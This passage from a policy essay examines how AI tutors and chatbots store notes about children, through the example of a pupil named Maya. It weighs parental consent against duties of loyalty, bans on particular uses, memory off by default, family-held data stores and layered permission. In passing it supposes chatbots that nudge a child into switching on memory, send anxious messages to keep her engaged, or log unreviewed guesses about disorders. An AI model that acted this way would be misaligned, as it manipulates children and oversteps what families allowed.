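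A later poll found slightly more consultation. The National Parents Union's *February 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,511 public school parents, conducted from 12 to 18 February. Asked whether the school had sought "input or feedback" from parents on AI tools that school year, 30% said yes, 57% said no and 13% were unsure. Only 37% said the school had provided information about its AI policies. The true figure may be lower. In the nationally representative panel used for *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not*, from the Center on Reinventing Public Education, 96% of families with a child in elementary school and 83% of those with a child in secondary school either said the school had not told them of an AI policy or did not know of one. The February poll used people who had signed up to take online surveys, and they may pay more attention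 than most.

At home, many parents do not know there is anything to consent to. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents between 25 September and 9 October 2025. In the survey, 51% of parents said that, as far as they knew, their teen used AI chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. About four in ten parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots. Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teen getting emotional support or advice from one, so many would probably refuse to allow a note like the one about Maya's panic if asked.

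The Family Online Safety Institute's *New Fosi Research* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 American and Australian families, shows a similar gap. 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had.

Few adults read privacy notices. In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 American adults in June 2019, 9% said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, and 36% said they never did. People may also exaggerate how carefully they read. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 university students signed up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the average reading time was 73 seconds for a text that should have taken about half an hour. Almost nobody noticed that the terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

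*How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a Count on Mothers survey of 2,290 American mothers with a child under 21 at home. Only one in five felt that they both understood how AI tools could affect privacy and could keep their child's information safe. Another 39% either did not know that technology tools collected their children's data or did not understand how.

Parents use parental controls more than they read policies, but use is far from universal. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Connected and Protected* describes a national survey of 1,000 American children aged 10 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents in February and March 2025. Around half of the parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles, according to the institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025).

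Fewer parents seem to use controls inside a single app. Social Media Today cites a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. According to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026), the number of supervised American teenagers has more than doubled since 2025, but they could still be a minority.

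A parent who does turn on a control may also get less than they expect. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no parental alerts about those discussions.

### The arguments against relying on consent

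Better notices would help with some of this, but the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in a 2013 article that the usual approach fails even for well-informed people. He calls this approach "privacy self-management", in which the law gives people information and choices and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits. He argued that there are too many companies to assess, and that much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data later, in ways nobody could predict when they agreed. The dyscalculia note is a good example. Maya's father could reasonably consider a wrong answer, a reversed digit and a remark about a test harmless individually, but the guess about dyscalculia came from combining them.

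Even a parent who foresees the risk may find it hard to refuse when the whole class uses the tutor. Laird and colleagues found that 72% of parents, but only 43% of teachers, thought parents should be able to opt their child out of AI tools before a class uses them. The teachers' reluctance is reasonable, since someone has to prepare the alternative lesson. But a right to opt out does little good if the children who use it are taught less well.

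One family's decision also affects others. If Maya's father refuses and a classmate's parents agree, the classmate can still type "Maya cried in the maths test", and the tutor can save that in the classmate's file. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a less obvious version of this problem in 2014 and called it the tyranny of the minority. If enough people share their data, a company can learn a pattern from them and apply it to everyone else. A vendor could learn from willing families which mistakes tend to go with dyscalculia, then use a single worksheet to guess whether Maya has it.

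Finally, the person who consents does not live with the result. Maya's father gets help with tonight's homework, but any embarrassment would fall on Maya years later. Pressing this argument very far would be unfair to parents, because most care about their children more than any regulator or company does. It is a better argument against letting schools consent to sensitive notes, since a school's interest in a pupil usually ends when the pupil leaves.

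### The case for keeping consent

In the same article, Solove warned that rules which replace people's choices can be paternalistic, because people want different things, and he did not conclude that the law should simply abolish consent. A mother who has dyscalculia might be grateful for an early hint that her daughter has it too, while another would be appalled that a maths program was diagnosing her child. A regulator cannot know which family it is dealing with. Ambrose argues for adjustable parental controls for the same reason.

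Consent is also a check on institutions. Venzke (2025), testifying to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union, recalled that FERPA's main sponsor, Senator James Buckley, worried about "secret school records" containing mistakes that could damage a pupil's prospects. But FERPA mostly lets parents see records when they ask, and does not oblige a school to tell them about any particular entry. When a school has to request consent, the family at least learns that there is something to ask about. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, wants schools to get parents' consent before exposing pupils to AI, according to GBH's *Poll shows most Mass. K-12 students have used AI for schoolwork* (2026).

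Parents' power to refuse a product matters more where regulators rarely act. In Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare*, Laird says that the penalty for breaking FERPA, the loss of federal funding, has been enforced "exactly zero times". A group of parents who refuse a product can cause a school more immediate trouble than a penalty it has little reason to expect.

Low awareness does not prove that parents are indifferent. In the National Parents Union's February poll, 40% wanted to be involved in decisions about AI at their child's school and felt they knew enough, and another 39% wanted to be involved but needed more information. Only 16% preferred to leave the decisions to the school. Telling a pollster this takes little effort, and the figures on parental controls suggest that fewer parents would do the work of being involved. Still, schools that have told parents nothing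 have little reason to blame them for being uninformed.

These arguments support a parent's right to refuse much better than they support treating a parent's agreement as sufficient. If Maya's father refuses to let the system keep a note about her health, his refusal protects her privacy even if he misunderstood the product, but his agreement would protect her only if he knew what he was agreeing to. Solove took a similar view in his 2024 article *Murky Consent*, which proposed that most privacy consent should give a company only weak and limited permission, with legal duties that continue afterwards.

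### A duty to act in the child's interests

Five alternatives would limit consent or replace it. They would treat Maya's notes quite differently:

| Alternative | "Has mastered fractions, weak on ratios" | "Says she panics in timed tests" | "May have dyscalculia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-interests duty | Allowed while it helps her learn | Allowed only for uses that help her | Hard to justify without a qualified reviewer |
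| Bans on particular uses | Allowed | Depends on the wording of the ban | Forbidden, if the ban covers guesses about disorders |
| Memory off by default | Not saved until someone turns memory on | The same | The same |
| Memory held by family or school | Lent to the tutor for each session | Lent only if the family chooses | Held as a proposal that the family can reject |
| Layered permission | The school decides | Maya and her father must both agree | A qualified person reviews it before her father decides |

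There is little evidence about how well any of the alternatives to consent would work. Saha and colleagues found that even when researchers had evaluated protections for young people, they often measured technical performance rather than whether children were safer. The case for each alternative therefore rests mainly on argument and experience in other fields.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that some companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The Children's Code already makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. India's data protection law goes further in one respect by forbidding any processing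 likely to harm a child's well-being, even with a parent's consent.

A duty improves on consent because it continues after sign-up, so it covers notes that nobody foresaw. Under that duty, the home chatbot could use the panic note to suggest untimed practice, but not to send Maya a worried message every evening before a test so that she kept coming back.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against this idea in 2019. They pointed out that doctors are paid to make patients better, but many online companies earn money by holding users' attention and collecting their data. The companies' directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may want the opposite of what users need. Supporters reply that directors must obey the law while pursuing profits, so a statute that put the child first would settle the conflict.

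That answers the point about company law, but "best interests" remains vague. A vendor could argue that saving the dyscalculia note serves Maya, because children with the disorder do better with early support. Her father might disagree, but the vendor would decide first. More specific obligations would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* suggests that states write model contract clauses on data minimisation and audit rights, and require a review of high-risk systems before schools use them. Someone other than the vendor would then check whether the tutor needed a note about disorders.

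### Bans on particular uses

A ban applies whatever a parent, school or child has agreed to. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way a person types. On that reading, the ban would cover a tutor that inferred panic from Maya's expression or keystrokes, but not one that inferred it from the content of her messages.

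Bans on commercial uses are popular. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), which draws on two polls of American parents that year, reports that 86% want technology companies banned from "harvesting" children's data. "Harvesting" is a loaded word, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure. The wording matters even more for bans on AI itself. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75% of parents in a July YouGov survey of 2,000 supported a pause on introducing AI into schools. The National Parents Union says that parents don't want bans, and cites the 1% who want no screen time for learning. Both results can be true, because a parent can welcome laptops and still want schools to wait before introducing AI.

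When parents agree to a tutor, hardly any of them have crime prediction or immigration enforcement in mind. In the surveys by Laird and colleagues, 20% of teachers said their school or district analysed student data to predict who might commit a crime or an act of violence, and 17% said it shared student data with immigration enforcement. About two-thirds of parents were concerned about each. A memory file would reveal much more for either purpose than a list of grades. Banning these uses would take away very little that parents want.

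*Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance* (Langevine, 2026), a policy memo mainly about universities, proposes forbidding non-educational uses of derived data, such as engagement scores, unless the person opts in. Exceptions like this need care, because for children an opt-in would bring back consent through a sign-up screen, with all its problems.

A ban on storing guesses about disorders would remove Maya's third note. A vendor might try to get around the ban by writing "needs number lines and extra time" instead. That would be an improvement because it would help her without labelling her, as long as the entry was used only as a teaching setting.

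The strongest objection to bans is that they can also cut children off from helpful tools, as Ambrose warns. If Maya really has dyscalculia, but her father cannot pay for an assessment and her teacher has 30 other pupils, the software might be the first to detect it. Restrictions on training have a drawback too. Kristen DiCerbo of Khan Academy told Axios that training on a diverse set of student data would make models less biased, although Khanmigo's underlying models don't train on what pupils and teachers submit.

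A narrow ban can address the first worry. It could stop a tutor from quietly recording guesses about disorders while still letting a school run a proper screening programme, with trained staff and the parents' knowledge. The worry about training data is harder to answer. A company could recruit families who volunteer their children's work, but volunteers are unlikely to represent all children, so a ban on training would probably make some models a little worse for pupils missing from the data.

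### Memory off by default

The Children's Code favours starting with memory off, and Google already does so for minors. The survey evidence is the best argument for this, because if about half of parents never touch the controls, their children get whatever setting the service starts with. Maya's chatbot keeps all three notes if memory starts on, because her father was busy, but keeps none if it starts off, until someone makes a choice.

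But a company that wants people to change a default can often persuade them to, as Lauren Willis showed in a 2013 article about American banks. A 2010 federal rule stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card payments unless the customer had opted in. Banks campaigned hard for customers to opt in, and many of the most frequent overdrafters did. A chatbot is in an even better position to persuade, because it can ask "Shall I remember this so I can help you better next time?" while Maya is stuck on a ratio problem, and she will probably say yes.

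The law could address this by regulating how companies ask for consent as well as the default setting. It could allow a company to ask only once in a given period, require it to ask the parent of a young child, and require separate switches for skills, feelings and health. Without separate switches, one tap would turn on all three of Maya's notes.

At school, the record of skills should be an exception, so that pupils whose parents never reply still get suitable exercises.

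### Memory that the family or school holds

Someone other than the vendor can keep the memory file. Solid, a project started by Tim Berners-Lee, lets each person keep their data in an online store, called a pod, and give applications permission to read or write particular parts of it. Some schools and employers already use something similar, a learning record store, which collects records from several learning products in one database.

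When Maya opens the tutor, it could request what it needs from her store and receive only the fractions note. When she finishes, it would send back any new entries as proposals and delete its own copy. "May have dyscalculia" would be labelled as the tutor's guess and would enter her file only if her father accepted it. Both of her products would read from the same store, so a correction would reach both.

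European law partly supports this idea. The GDPR's right to data portability lets people move their data to another service if the original service relied on consent or a contract to process it. Regulators interpret this right as covering data a person supplied and records of their activity, but not conclusions a company drew from them. Maya could move her answers to another service, but the company might not have to transfer the tutor's estimate of her skills.

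The obvious weakness of lending information is that once the tutor has read the fractions note, nothing in the store can remove that information from the tutor. But contracts can forbid vendors to keep copies, and auditors can use planted entries to check whether vendors comply, as they could to check deletion.

A harder problem is who would look after the store. Parents who do not open a settings page are unlikely to manage a database, so the most organised families would benefit most. If Maya's father managed the store, he would see every remark about her feelings, including any she wanted to keep from him. A school could run the store for all its pupils, which would help the families with the least time. But some schools have worse security than their vendors, and the school's copy would then be the main target for theft. This option looks most useful for records of skills, which several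 products can share and which would do limited harm if leaked.

### Permission in layers

The closest model for combining a school's, a parent's and a child's decisions comes from medical research. Under the American rules for federally funded studies, an independent board must first approve any research on children. Then a parent gives permission, and a child who is old enough gives assent. If a study carries more than minor risk and offers the child no direct benefit, both parents must normally agree. A child who refuses is usually left out, unless the study offers an important benefit that the child can't get elsewhere.

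Maya's school or district would act as the board and decide which kinds of note the tutor could ever write. It could approve the record of skills for everyone and simply tell families about it. The tutor would need both Maya and her father to agree to remarks about feelings. Her father would have to decide about the whole category in advance, because asking him about the panic note itself would reveal it. Nobody could authorise the dyscalculia note until a qualified person had looked at Maya's work.

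Critics could fairly say that three badly informed signatures are no better than one. Collecting three would also slow everything down. If the school, the parent and the child each agreed 90% of the time, independently, all three would agree only about 73% of the time (0.9³). This would be a serious problem if every note needed every signature. But the skills record would need none from the family, so the lesson could go ahead, and if a signature were missing for the other notes, the tutor would only save less.

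The school's layer also adds a person with the time and authority to question the vendor before any child uses the product, which individual consent cannot provide. Parents could take part in that stage too. Five parents who studied a product properly would probably protect Maya's class better than 25 who clicked "agree". Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* argues for bringing parents into schools' decisions about AI.

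A chatbot used at home has no school to play this part, so the law would have to provide the first layer. It could forbid consumer chatbots from storing guesses about a child's health and require them to keep memory off until a parent and child had chosen what to save. Maya and her father would then only have to decide whether the chatbot should remember her progress in maths and perhaps her nerves before a test, a choice they could understand well enough to make.
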